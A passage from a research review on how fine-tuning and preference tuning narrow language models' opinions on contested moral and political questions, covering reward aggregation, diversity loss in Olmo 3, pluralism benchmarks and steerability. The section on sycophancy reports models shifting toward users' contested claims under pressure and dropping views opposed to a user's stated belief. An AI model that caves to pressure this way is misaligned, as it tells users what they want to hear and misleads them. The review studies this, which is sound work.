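Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average values from comparisons of this kind. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous, because it would favour the people with the most extreme preferences.

With more than two answers, pooling comparisons can even reverse a majority preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons each answer wins against the alternatives. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer an assisted-dying law limited to the terminally ill, then a broader law, then a ban. The other 40 percent prefer a ban, then the limited law, then the broader one. If raters compare every pair equally often, the limited law wins 80 percent of its comparisons, the ban 40 percent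 and the broader law 30 percent. The reward model will rank the ban above the broader law, although 60 percent of people prefer the broader law. The opinion that tuning amplifies therefore depends partly on which alternatives the developer included.

### Causes outside the objective

The formula amplifies the raters' opinions, which may differ from the public's. OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors for InstructGPT would have been a small sample even if the company had chosen them at random. If the public splits 60/40 in favour of assisted dying, a random group of 40 people has about a 7 percent chance of containing a majority against it. If only 45 percent of the raters were in favour, a model tuned at λ = 0.1 would say yes only 12 percent of the time, even though 60 percent of the public would.

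Written guidelines can concentrate opinion before tuning begins. If raters follow a guideline to prefer replies that leave the decision to the patient, they may make the same choice even when they disagree with one another. A 95/5 split in the ratings then produces a model whose answers split 95/5 even at λ = 1, where tuning adds no amplification.

Guidelines can also conflict. In the Anthropic dataset, one set of raters chose the more helpful reply and another the more harmless one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to elicit harmful replies from a chatbot. The model trained on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4 percent of cases, the one trained on the harmlessness ratings in 3.7 percent, and the one trained on both in 25.1 percent. The combined model's training data did not indicate which instruction each rater had followed.

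A preference among raters for assertive answers would have a similar effect. If 60 percent of raters prefer a reply that takes a position to one that weighs both sides, the model will take a position 98 percent of the time at λ = 0.1, even if the raters have no shared view about which position is right. This is a conjecture, but some evidence is consistent with it. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tests three preference-tuning methods on the same dataset and reports results for abortion, immigration and climate change. The share of neutral answers fell in all nine combinations of method and topic, by 5 to 24 percentage points. The paper does not test whether assertiveness was the reason.

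The same study suggests that supervised fine-tuning usually influences a model's stances more than preference tuning does. Bhatia and colleagues tracked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through training with 550 questions on 11 topics, and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supporting, neutral or opposing. They fine-tuned copies of the same base model on different datasets. Fine-tuning the small Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 points, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a machine-written set of instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

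Preference tuning afterwards changed these stances much less on average, though one method still raised support on climate change by 27 points. The preferred and rejected replies in standard datasets tend to express almost the same values, so the reward gap between stances is small and preference tuning has little to amplify. The study measured each model's average stance across the questions on a topic, so it doesn't show how often a model would repeat the same answer to one question.

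### Tracing the loss through Olmo 3

The theory predicts that preference tuning will remove variety, while the stance data point to the stage before it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared the stages directly in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published copies from every stage. They used the versions with 7 billion parameters and followed three routes from the same base model:

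- **Think** models write out their reasoning before answering. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples from only two "teacher" models, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They started from the fine-tuned Think model and had further fine-tuning on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, then the same later stages.
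- **RL-Zero** models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

For each prompt, the researchers collected 16 replies and converted each into a point based on its meaning, as Yang and colleagues did. Semantic diversity is the average distance between the points. The study covers 15 tasks, including prompts from PRISM, a collection of questions, many about values, from people in 75 countries. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Because of rounding, some rows don't add up exactly to their totals.

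| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero, all tasks | none | none | −7 | 93 |
| Think, PRISM | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22 |
| Instruct, PRISM | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 |
| RL-Zero, PRISM | none | none | −5 | 95 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the loss of diversity on both training routes that included it, and it reduced diversity more on the PRISM prompts than on the average task. This fits the theory that a model trained to predict the answers of two teachers will vary about as much as those teachers do. The Instruct model regained some diversity when it was retrained on broader data, which also suggests that the sources of the data affect diversity. But the Instruct and Think models had different starting points as well as different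 data, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

The DPO results agree with the formula in one respect. DPO removed much more variety from the Instruct model, which had more left to lose. Karouzos and colleagues explain that once a model's replies are nearly alike, the preferred and rejected replies are nearly alike too, so the model can learn little from comparing them.

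The RL-Zero results show why the assumption about reward matters. These models were trained without a KL penalty, so the simplest version of the theory would predict complete collapse onto the highest-scoring answer, but they kept 95 percent of their diversity on PRISM. This is probably partly because most of their rewards concerned mathematics, code and following instructions, so training did little to favor one moral answer over another. Short training could also explain the result. However, an AI judge preferred the RL-Zero models' PRISM replies to the base model's in only 52 to 63 percent of comparisons, compared with more than 90 percent for the finished Think and Instruct models.

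Given those preferences, tuning may have mainly removed bad answers. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity again among the correct answers only. Any loss of diversity that remains means the model has narrowed its range of correct answers, and the rest of the loss came from eliminating errors. The share of the loss that remained was 83 percent for following format instructions and between 57 and 64 percent for mathematics. For two sets of programming problems, it was 38 percent and less than 10 percent.

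No one can do the same for assisted dying, because there is no agreed set of correct answers. The 78 percent loss on PRISM therefore includes both lost viewpoints and the removal of rambling or irrelevant text, and the share of each is unknown. Lake, Choi and Durrett argue that quality control explains much of the loss.

Text similarity is also an imperfect guide to stance. Karouzos and colleagues separately measured how much replies contradicted one another, using a score on which values above 1 mean contradictions outweigh agreement. On PRISM, the base model scored 1.09, the finished Think model 1.04 and the Instruct model 0.95. The Think model had lost nearly four-fifths of its semantic diversity, yet its replies contradicted one another almost as much as the base model's did. The researchers could not tell whether these contradictions reflected a real range of positions or incoherence.

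### The share due to preference tuning

On the PRISM prompts, DPO accounts for about 4 percent of the Think model's total loss of diversity and 14 percent of the Instruct model's. Across all 15 tasks, the figures are about 6 and 35 percent. So in this family of models, preference tuning itself caused less than half of the narrowing, and only a small part of it on value-laden prompts.

These shares depend on the order of the stages, because DPO can remove only the diversity that fine-tuning has left. On PRISM, DPO removed about a third of the Instruct model's remaining diversity and a tenth of the Think model's. The split was also different for OLMo 2, an older related model, whose error in Jang and colleagues' sampling test rose about as much during DPO as during supervised fine-tuning. We can't tell the usual proportion from one model family at one size, particularly since the companies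 behind the leading assistants use different data.

Preference tuning can have a much larger effect when the preferred and rejected answers differ clearly in values. Bhatia and colleagues found that it changed models' stances once they built a dataset with that contrast. Dierking and colleagues trained models on questions where one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice over group loyalty, was always the preferred answer. DPO, RLHF and supervised fine-tuning all made that side increasingly dominant in the models' default answers. The shift extended to questions about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of the training data, and it occurred even when the base model had leaned the other way. A developer could therefore narrow a model's answers on assisted dying without training it on any questions about that topic.

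## Whether the variety moves inside a single answer

*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* notes that researchers have shown narrowing mainly on multiple-choice questionnaires, or in free text through broad summary characteristics. An assistant may answer an open question about assisted dying with several paragraphs that give arguments on both sides. If it writes much the same paragraphs every time, its answers have very low entropy, but each reader may learn of more views than a short reply from the base model would have mentioned.

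### From many short answers to one long one

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that most of the apparent loss of variety occurs because tuning suppresses irrelevant and unhelpful replies and gathers the useful content of the rest into one longer reply. In their account, the model's replies resemble one another, so it loses distributional pluralism, but it gains Overton pluralism because each reply covers more of the reasonable answers.

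The tuning formula allows variety to move inside a single answer. If most raters prefer two-sided replies about assisted dying to one-sided ones, tuning can make nearly every reply two-sided. The replies are then as concentrated as those of the invented tuned model, but each one contains both positions.

Lake and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version. They used 434 yes/no questions on controversial topics from the ConflictingQA dataset and 50 open-ended questions such as "Who is the greatest woman in history?" They drew five replies per question and measured the overlap between pairs of replies, which is the number of word stems the two share divided by the number that appear in either. On ConflictingQA, the overlap averaged 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, so tuning made the replies more alike. The chat model's replies were also about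 eleven times as long.

To find out what the chat model had left out, the researchers had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base reply was and how fully a chat reply covered its content. On the open-ended questions, the chat reply usually covered the helpful base replies, and the base replies with content it left out tended to be unhelpful. GPT-4 also sorted the ConflictingQA replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most base replies took one side, while most chat replies presented both. The chat model's five replies to a question usually fell into the same category.

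Few of the questions were about morality. They came from ConflictingQA, which Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built for *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* to study which web pages sway a model's answer. GPT-4 wrote the questions, across 191 categories, and many concern facts, such as whether antidepressants work better than a placebo or whether bees are the most important pollinators. A few come closer to values, such as whether humans are fundamentally good or evil. Santurkar and Sorensen studied subjective questions, but Lake and colleagues call the loss of variety on those a different notion of diversity and did not explore it.

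Their measures could also miss the loss of an uncommon view. The baseline is the base model's five replies, which the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. In a choice between two answers, that setting reduces an answer's probability from 10 percent to about 1 percent. A minority position on assisted dying would rarely appear among the five replies, so the measures would not detect its absence from the chat reply. The label "both" is also coarse, because a reply with one argument for legalization and one against would receive it without mentioning a law limited to the terminally ill.

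A second experiment tested whether the base model could imitate the chat model without further training. The base model's prompt included examples of chat replies and a summary of the target reply. On the open-ended questions, its closest attempt had an overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's reply, compared with 0.34 among the chat model's own replies. This suggests that the base model could already produce replies like the chat model's, but it is not evidence that the chat model can still produce the base model's other replies.

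### Asking people whether a reply represents them

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, used people's own views as the standard instead of a base model's samples. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 15 questions on political issues such as the death penalty and 45 on values and everyday life, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. The 1,208 participants matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each answered three questions, which gives about 60 people per question. The method has four steps:

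1. Each participant writes a short answer, then reads replies from eight models and rates from 1 to 5 how well each reply represents their perspective.
2. The participant votes "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten answers that other participants wrote.
3. Software groups people who voted alike. Each group counts as one viewpoint, and the number of groups varies from question to question.
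4. A reply covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4, which means "mostly represented".

A reply's coverage is the share of the question's viewpoints that it covers, and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint by its share of the participants. On gun control, the software found six viewpoints. The reply from OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, for a coverage of 0.33. Those two viewpoints accounted for about 66 percent of the participants, so the weighted coverage was 0.66. The other seven models' replies covered none of the viewpoints.

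Adjusted for question difficulty, scores ranged from 0.350 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3. Replies that satisfied exactly one group per question would have scored 0.17, so a typical reply represents more than one view, as Lake and colleagues would expect. But many views remain uncovered, since the score is only 0.69 even when a view counts as covered if any of the eight replies covers it.

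The weighted results are less favourable. Replies that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52, and DeepSeek V3 was the only model to do better, at 0.53. The two versions can also give very different pictures of the same reply:

| Question | Viewpoints found | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: viewpoints covered (share of people) | o4-mini: viewpoints covered (share of people) |
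|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | 9 | 2 (3%) | 6 (46%) |
| Gay conversion therapy | 13 | 2 (82%) | 5 (87%) |
| Mass deportations | 11 | 4 (27%) | 4 (77%) |
| Gun control | 6 | 0 (0%) | 2 (66%) |

Claude's replies on conversion therapy and the death penalty covered the same number of viewpoints. The conversion therapy reply satisfied the great majority of participants and missed eleven small groups, while the death penalty reply satisfied almost nobody.

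A perfect score is probably unattainable because the groups are so finely divided. On the firing of government workers, the software found 19 groups among roughly 60 people. Participants approved of 85 percent of the statements from their own group, but also 49 percent of those from other groups, so some groups may differ more in emphasis than in position. The ratings also measure whether people feel represented, so someone might give a low rating to a reply that states their view accurately and then argues against it.

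OvertonBench measures how much a single reply covers, but all eight models were tuned assistants, so it can't show whether tuning raised or lowered that coverage. To test the shift that Lake and colleagues describe, researchers would need people to rate replies from base models too.

Coverage is different from political neutrality. Seven of the models and the 15 political questions also appear in Model Slant, a study in which people compared pairs of replies and judged their political slant. Models judged more neutral tended to have lower coverage (correlation −0.41), but with only seven models, a correlation that strong would arise by chance more than one time in three. o4-mini had the highest coverage on these questions and was rated the second most slanted in Model Slant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a generic centrist reply can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views.

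Collecting new human ratings for every model is slow and expensive, so the benchmark has an automated version. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a participant's written answer and their ratings of seven replies, and predicts their rating of another. In tests on the political questions, the resulting model rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human rankings. That figure overstates how well the predictions match human ratings, because each test replaced the human ratings of only one model and kept those of the other seven. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, mainly because the predictions move Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to first. Without Claude, the correlation is 0.68. The automated version scores Grok-4 at 0.35, GPT-5.1 at 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.19, but confirming that order would require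 human ratings.

Automated scoring may also count a passing mention as real coverage. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from Reddit discussions and the debate site Kialo, found that language models overestimate the number of viewpoints and misclassify concessions, in which a writer grants an opposing point before rejecting it. A scoring model with these faults might treat "some people object, but they are mistaken" as fair coverage of the objection.

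### When the user has already taken a side

People who ask for advice often reveal what they think. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, measured how revealing a belief changes the reply. Their framework, PluralEval, starts from about 1,200 Reddit threads on personal conflicts, economics and politics. It splits the comments into single claims and groups those that make the same point into viewpoints. A language model then checks which viewpoints a reply contains. When the prompt also stated the user's own belief, replies covered fewer viewpoints, and the missing ones were mainly those opposed to the user's. This happened even though the prompt asked for a list of opinions that people might hold.

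Including a belief in the prompt also made GPT-4.1 less accurate at identifying which opinions were popular. In replies to reviewers, Mundada and colleagues described a test that used the personal conflicts and required the model to pick the more upvoted of two opinions. Its accuracy was 77.4 percent with a neutral prompt and 71.2 percent when the prompt included a belief.

The automatic check agreed with human annotators on 80 percent of 100 test pairs. In most of its errors, it accepted an opinion that was on the same topic but made a subtly different point. The coverage figures are therefore probably too high, but this leniency doesn't easily explain the drop, since the same check applied to both kinds of prompt. Mundada and colleagues did not test base models, so their results don't show whether preference tuning causes the drop.

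PluralEval's viewpoints also all come from one website, Reddit. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a benchmark can measure coverage only relative to the views that its collection process can capture. PluralEval can't detect the loss of an opinion that nobody posted on Reddit, and OvertonBench can't detect the loss of one that none of its American participants held.

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they already believe. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that it can remove disagreement from individual conversations while leaving it intact in the totals. Suppose 60 percent of users say they favour legalizing assisted dying, 40 percent say they oppose it, and the model agrees with all of them. Its replies then split 60/40, like the public, and the total variation distance is zero. A model could therefore satisfy distributional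 pluralism across its conversations even though each user hears only their own opinion.

Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 two-turn conversations to test how assistants respond to pressure. In each one, a user asks for guidance and makes a contested claim, then insists on it without offering a new argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved toward the user's view in 73 percent of the conversations. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of them, did so in 81 percent. When Claude changed its position, annotators judged that it had a principled reason in 18 percent of cases, had given in to pressure in 49 percent, and had done some of both in the rest. Claude acknowledged that its view was partial in only 25 percent of its first replies, and in 12 percent of its replies after the user insisted.

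These rates don't describe ordinary conversations, because the researchers designed the second message as a stress test. A third of the users' claims were also broadly correct, so moving toward those claims was not a fault. Both models did best on disputes about facts, where they sometimes held firm on the evidence, and worst on interpersonal and professional questions, which are closer to moral questions because they depend on values.

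Training can reduce sycophancy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tests models on pairs of stories that describe the same conflict from each party's side. A sycophantic model tells both narrators that they did nothing wrong. The paper's training method, PlurPO, produced the lowest rate of this error among the methods compared, and the model trained with it blamed both narrators about as often as it cleared both. The test measures only verdicts, so a model could judge both narrators consistently without explaining the other side to either.

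### Rewarding coverage directly

Developers can also train a model to include several views in every reply. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, did this with small open models. They started from ValuePrism, a dataset of social situations with a list of relevant perspectives for each, and cleaned it so that every situation had at least five distinct ones. They first fine-tuned each model on 16,000 example replies that list the perspectives and then summarize them. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote a group of replies to each prompt, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average:

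reward = coverage points + uniqueness points + format points

Coverage, worth up to 1.5 points, is the share of reference perspectives that the reply matches. A program compares sentences by meaning and allows each reference perspective only one match, so a reply can't earn credit twice for the same idea. Uniqueness, worth up to 0.3 points, is the share of the listed perspectives that are distinct from one another. Correct formatting is worth up to 0.2 points.

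Preference tuning concentrates a model's output on high-reward replies. With an ordinary reward, this can make a view rare if replies that express it score slightly lower. With the coverage reward, the highest-scoring reply contains all the reference views, so a model that gives nearly the same reply every time can still present all of them to every user.

On test questions from the same dataset, another model estimated how strongly each reply expressed the reference perspectives, on a scale of 0 to 100. Before this training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 27 when explicitly asked for multiple perspectives. After training, it scored 47 without being asked. GPT-5.4 scored 39 when explicitly asked. On an adapted version of OvertonBench with an automated judge, the Qwen3 model improved less, from 0.34 to 0.43, just below GPT-5.4 at 0.44.

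Without the uniqueness points, a 3-billion-parameter model's replies kept growing during training, which Fu and colleagues interpret as padding to collect more coverage points. Adding the uniqueness points made the length level off. But when the researchers raised the weight on uniqueness from a fifth of the coverage weight to equal weight, the score on questions with five reference perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

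The reference perspectives are also a weak stand-in for public disagreement. An OpenAI model wrote the originals and people then reviewed them, though Fu and colleagues call them human perspectives. Reviewers can remove a poor perspective more easily than they can notice a missing one. If the OpenAI model's range of opinions had already narrowed, the new model would learn to cover that narrower range thoroughly. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset may favour the values of majority groups.

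### Listing views and weighing them

Unweighted coverage gives the same value to a view held by 2 people in 60 as to one held by 37. A reply that aims for full coverage therefore has to include the views of small groups, and readers who see two paragraphs of equal length may conclude that opinion is evenly divided. A two-sided reply about assisted dying, on which the invented public splits 60/40, can look just like one about an issue on which people split 95/5.

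A shift from "yes" or "no" to "both" is not always an improvement, because it can create false balance. The risk is clearest on factual questions. For example, ConflictingQA includes the question of whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. In the stance analysis by Lake and colleagues, a reply that presented both answers would count as more pluralistic than a plain "no". Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer doesn't fully prevent this, since an answer can qualify just by being popular.

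The weighted OvertonScore gives a model more credit for representing large groups, but it doesn't reward telling the reader which groups are large. A reply could present six positions on gun control as equally common and still earn a perfect score on both versions. Stating percentages would correct that impression, and experiments by Jang and colleagues suggest that models can estimate them fairly well. But a view's popularity is a poor guide to the strength of the arguments for it, and there is no agreed way to measure that strength on a moral question.

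A reply can also describe every position and endorse only one. Suppose the tuned model explains three positions on assisted dying fairly, then concludes in favour of legalization 98 times in 100. Its coverage may be high, but the entropy of its conclusions is only 0.14 bits. Readers who skip to the conclusion miss the opposing arguments, and nearly all of them get the same verdict. Researchers can detect this only if they record the position a reply endorses separately from the positions it describes.

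## Whether a tuned model can still argue the other side

A model that answers yes to the assisted-dying question 98 times in 100 may still be able to write a persuasive speech against legalization. Neutral prompts can't show whether it can, so Dierking and colleagues separately measured the model's default answers and its ability to depart from them during training. *Default collapse* is their term for the concentration of a model's default answers on one perspective, and *steerability loss* is their term for a decline in its ability to adopt another perspective when told to.

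### Training models toward one side

The experiments use CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students reviewed them. Each question offers two actions, one for each end of one of the psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. One dimension runs from collectivism to individualism. Another concerns uncertainty, and one of its questions is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Both actions are reasonable, so a model has no factual or safety grounds for rejecting either.

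For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each end, which makes twelve copies. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF to Llama-3.1. They increased the pressure by training for longer and, with DPO and RLHF, by lowering λ. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on another 1,536, of which 826 came from the two held-out topics, work and family.

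Three tests use the same two-option questions. In the default test, the model chooses what it would do, and the prompt gives no perspective. In the steering test, the prompt describes one end of the dimension as a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and instructs the model to follow it even against its own inclination. In the recognition test, the prompt gives the same principle, but the model only has to identify which option fits it better. A question counts as steerable in the second test, or recognized in the third, only if the model picks the right option for both ends of the dimension.

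The table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning on test questions. The upper rows are for Llama-3.1 on CDEval, and the lower rows are for the same experiment repeated with political questions from Pew surveys. Default figures start at 50 percent because they are averages across copies of the model trained in opposite directions.

| | Before | After one-sided training | After recognition retraining |
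|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural values: default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Cultural values: steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Cultural values: both sides recognized | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Pew politics: default on the trained side | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| Pew politics: steerable to both sides | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Pew politics: both sides recognized | 13% | 33% | 64% |

On the CDEval questions, the default collapsed early in the first pass through the data. Steerability had fallen to 27 percent after 48 of more than 1,300 updates. By the end, the model chose the trained side almost every time, whichever principle it was told to follow. Steerability was also about 1 percent on work and family questions, so the loss extended beyond the training topics.

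The difference between default collapse and steerability loss was clearest under DPO. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every value of λ, the strength of the KL penalty, but a stronger penalty preserved much more of the model's steerability. The model could still follow both principles on more than 80 percent of questions at λ = 2, but on fewer than 25 percent at λ = 0.05.

In the RLHF runs, Dierking and colleagues also tested the effect of disagreement among raters by reversing the preferred answer on a random 25 or 45 percent of the training questions. At the weakest penalty, λ = 0.001, models trained on the 75/25 data defaulted to the trained side 93 percent of the time, about the same as with unanimous data (92 percent). With the 55/45 data, the figure was 70 percent. Much of the dissent was lost in the reward models, before the language model's own training began.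 The reward models built from 75/25 data had learned the majority's general outlook and applied it almost everywhere, scoring the majority's side higher on at least 92 percent of training questions even though a quarter of the training questions carried the opposite label.

These RLHF figures are less reliable than the fine-tuning ones. The models learned to produce whole answer sentences, but the tests measured the probabilities of the letters A and B. After RLHF on unanimous data, the two letters together averaged 13 to 41 percent of the probability, depending on λ. Some fine-tuned copies had much higher letter probabilities, and their steerability was just as close to zero.

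### Arguments survive longer than choices

Tuned models were better at expressing the opposing view when the researchers removed the answer options and asked for a few sentences. A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 7, with 4 as balanced. Llama-3.1's default replies moved toward the trained side, from 4.00 to 5.54 in the first 48 updates and to 6.09 by the end. When told to argue the opposite side, the model scored 6.28 for compliance before training, 5.94 after 48 updates and 5.12 at the end. At one late checkpoint, it picked the trained option under nearly every instruction, but its written answers still leaned toward whichever side the prompt requested.

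For someone who wants a speech against assisted dying, a model's written answers matter more than its multiple-choice answers. The written answers suggest that the tuned model still argues the other side, but less strongly than before. Free-text steering also got worse under RLHF, and the decline tracked the length of training more closely than the value of λ.

Steering can fail because a model can't identify which answer fits the requested principle, or because it can but still gives its usual answer. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. On most CDEval questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognize the fitting answer when tested on that separately, and "won't" failures were a small share.

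It may be too strong to say that the tuned model can't argue the other side. The recognition test requires two correct answers, so a model guessing at random would pass 25 percent of the time, and one that always picked the trained side would never pass. Llama's 11 percent is below chance, which suggests that it tended to choose one option whatever the question. The free-text answers also show that it could still draw on the opposing view.

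The retraining experiment fits this reading. The researchers retrained the collapsed copies of Llama-3.1 only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. The retraining used only a small number of updates, far too few to teach six cultural outlooks from scratch, but it raised recognition and steerability from near zero to over 90 percent. Ten of the twelve copies kept their trained default on at least 92 percent of questions. The clearest exception was a copy trained to favour tradition and present benefits over future rewards, which kept its default on only 35 percent. Free-text steering also recovered, although 13 percent of the retrained models' replies were unusable.

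Dierking and colleagues don't claim that losing recognition causes the loss of steerability. The two prompts have similar wording, so practice on one task may carry over to the other. The Pew results are another reason for caution about a causal link. The Pew questions divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans, or atheists from Protestants, with at least 65 percent of each group on its own side. Before the one-sided training, the model could be steered toward both political groups' answers on 46 percent of questions but recognized both groups' answers on only 13 percent. Whatever links the two abilities on CDEval, a model can evidently pass the steering test without passing the recognition test. Training then raised recognition on the Pew questions while steerability fell.

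Developers train assistants toward many aims at once, whereas Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one end of a single value. They present this design as a way to isolate one pressure, not as a model of commercial practice. They also ran each configuration only once. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished assistant when they started, so its results show what an extra one-sided stage does to a tuned model. Released models give better evidence of what ordinary post-training does.

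### Released models

*Spectrum Tuning* also compares its base and tuned models on tasks where the model reads a description and some examples, then predicts what comes next. A typical task gives the model some of one person's survey answers and has it predict another. In 76 comparisons of accuracy, the tuned version was significantly worse in 35, better in 7 and not clearly different in most of the rest. The tasks cover much more than morality. On the World Values Survey, tuning lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points, a very small loss compared with the collapse on CDEval.

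The same tuned models matched or outperformed their base versions on most tests of general ability that also used examples. So they could still learn from a prompt, but they had more trouble when it called for an unfamiliar pattern of answers. The researchers suggest that tuning may instil expectations too strong for a few examples to override.

Most users give a model an instruction rather than a set of examples. *IssueBench* tests whether models follow such instructions, using writing requests on 212 political issues, each in a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". GPT-4o-mini consistently took the requested side on 79 percent of issues in the positive version and 93 percent in the negative one. Some of the failures are desirable, because 25 of the issues concern crime or hateful ideologies that few people want a model to praise. The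 two least steerable models consistently took the requested side about 58 percent of the time.

On 36 percent of issues when asked for a positive text, and 41 percent when asked for a negative one, GPT-4o-mini typically took the requested side but added points against it. That may help a reader who wants balance, but it weakens a debate speech. The more often the model wrote purely favourable texts about an issue when the request was neutral, the less often it wrote purely critical ones on request (a correlation of −0.65). The models tested date from 2024.

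Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *CLASH*, found a similar but less general pattern in moral dilemmas. They collected 345 high-stakes cases from medicine, business, journalism and politics, and wrote descriptions of people who would see each case differently. The model has to say whether a given person would find an action acceptable, with "ambiguous" as a third option. To measure steering between two competing values, the researchers first record which value the model favours without any description. Steerability is the share of the remaining distance that a description then covers:

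steerability toward a value = distance moved toward it / distance available

Suppose a model scores 0.8 by default on a scale where 0 means always putting safety first and 1 means always putting self-esteem first. A description of someone who puts safety first lowers the score to 0.2. The score has moved 0.6 out of a possible 0.8, so the model's steerability toward safety is 75 percent.

Across value pairs and ten models, the more strongly a model preferred one value by default, the harder it tended to be to steer toward the opposing value. The correlation was modest overall (−0.24), stronger for Qwen (−0.63) and Llama (−0.55) models, and not statistically significant for Mistral, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5. Larger models were easier to steer than smaller ones. A strong default therefore suggests that a model will resist instructions in some model families, but it doesn't reliably predict this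 across all of them.

The newer models in the study were very good at applying a clear priority. When a person was described as acknowledging both values but putting one first, GPT-5 gave the right answer 95 percent of the time. When the person was torn equally between them, its accuracy fell to 24 percent, below the 33 percent expected from guessing. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95 and 51 percent in the same two cases. On the assisted-dying question, steering such a model could therefore recover the views of firm supporters and firm opponents, but the model would often misrepresent a nurse who found both positions compelling.

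Instructions are not always enough. *Geometry of Values* (2026) tested models on 12,000 two-option moral dilemmas and reports that instructions alone could not overturn entrenched preferences, even in GPT-5 mini. Fine-tuning small Llama models did change their priorities, and adding or subtracting the resulting changes in their internal numbers could reverse the order of two values without further training. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adjusting a few internal components while a model runs shifted its political leaning. Both methods require access to the model's internals, so developers and people who run open models can use them, but users of commercial chatbots cannot.

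Companies have begun to test for this kind of steerability. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair approaches one topic from opposing political sides, for example by requesting a persuasive essay for each side. The main score is the share of pairs in which the two replies are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 94 and 97 percent, GPT-5 scored 89 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66 percent. Refusal rates ranged from near zero for Grok 4 to 9 percent for Llama 4.

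Judging by those scores, the leading models of late 2025 can probably argue both sides of American politics, but the scores don't establish that the arguments represent each side faithfully. Anthropic wants Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in terms that side would recognize and support. But the grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test, and it compared the two replies with each other, so two equally shallow essays could score well. In a real test, conservatives would judge the conservative essay and liberals would judge the liberal one.

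### Stating a principle and naming a group

The descriptions in *CLASH* state what a person values. Users often supply only a label, such as "conservative" or "Nigerian", and leave the model to infer the person's values. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that labels for political ideology and personality changed models' moral judgments the most. Conservative personas gave more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberal personas to care and fairness.

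That contrast matches a well-known theory of how American liberals and conservatives differ, so it could reflect real knowledge, a textbook stereotype or both. It shows what Wu and Bodhwani call movement, but not fidelity. The tuned models in the interview study of economic opinions also changed their answers with the label, but they exaggerated the real differences between groups.

Giving a model examples of a group's opinions can work better than only naming the group. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, gave models a group's name together with a set of survey questions and that group's likely answers. A base model produced the answers without human input. It started from random answers and revised them repeatedly, keeping changes that made each answer easier to predict from all the others. The idea is that a group's position on one issue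 limits what it is likely to think about related ones.

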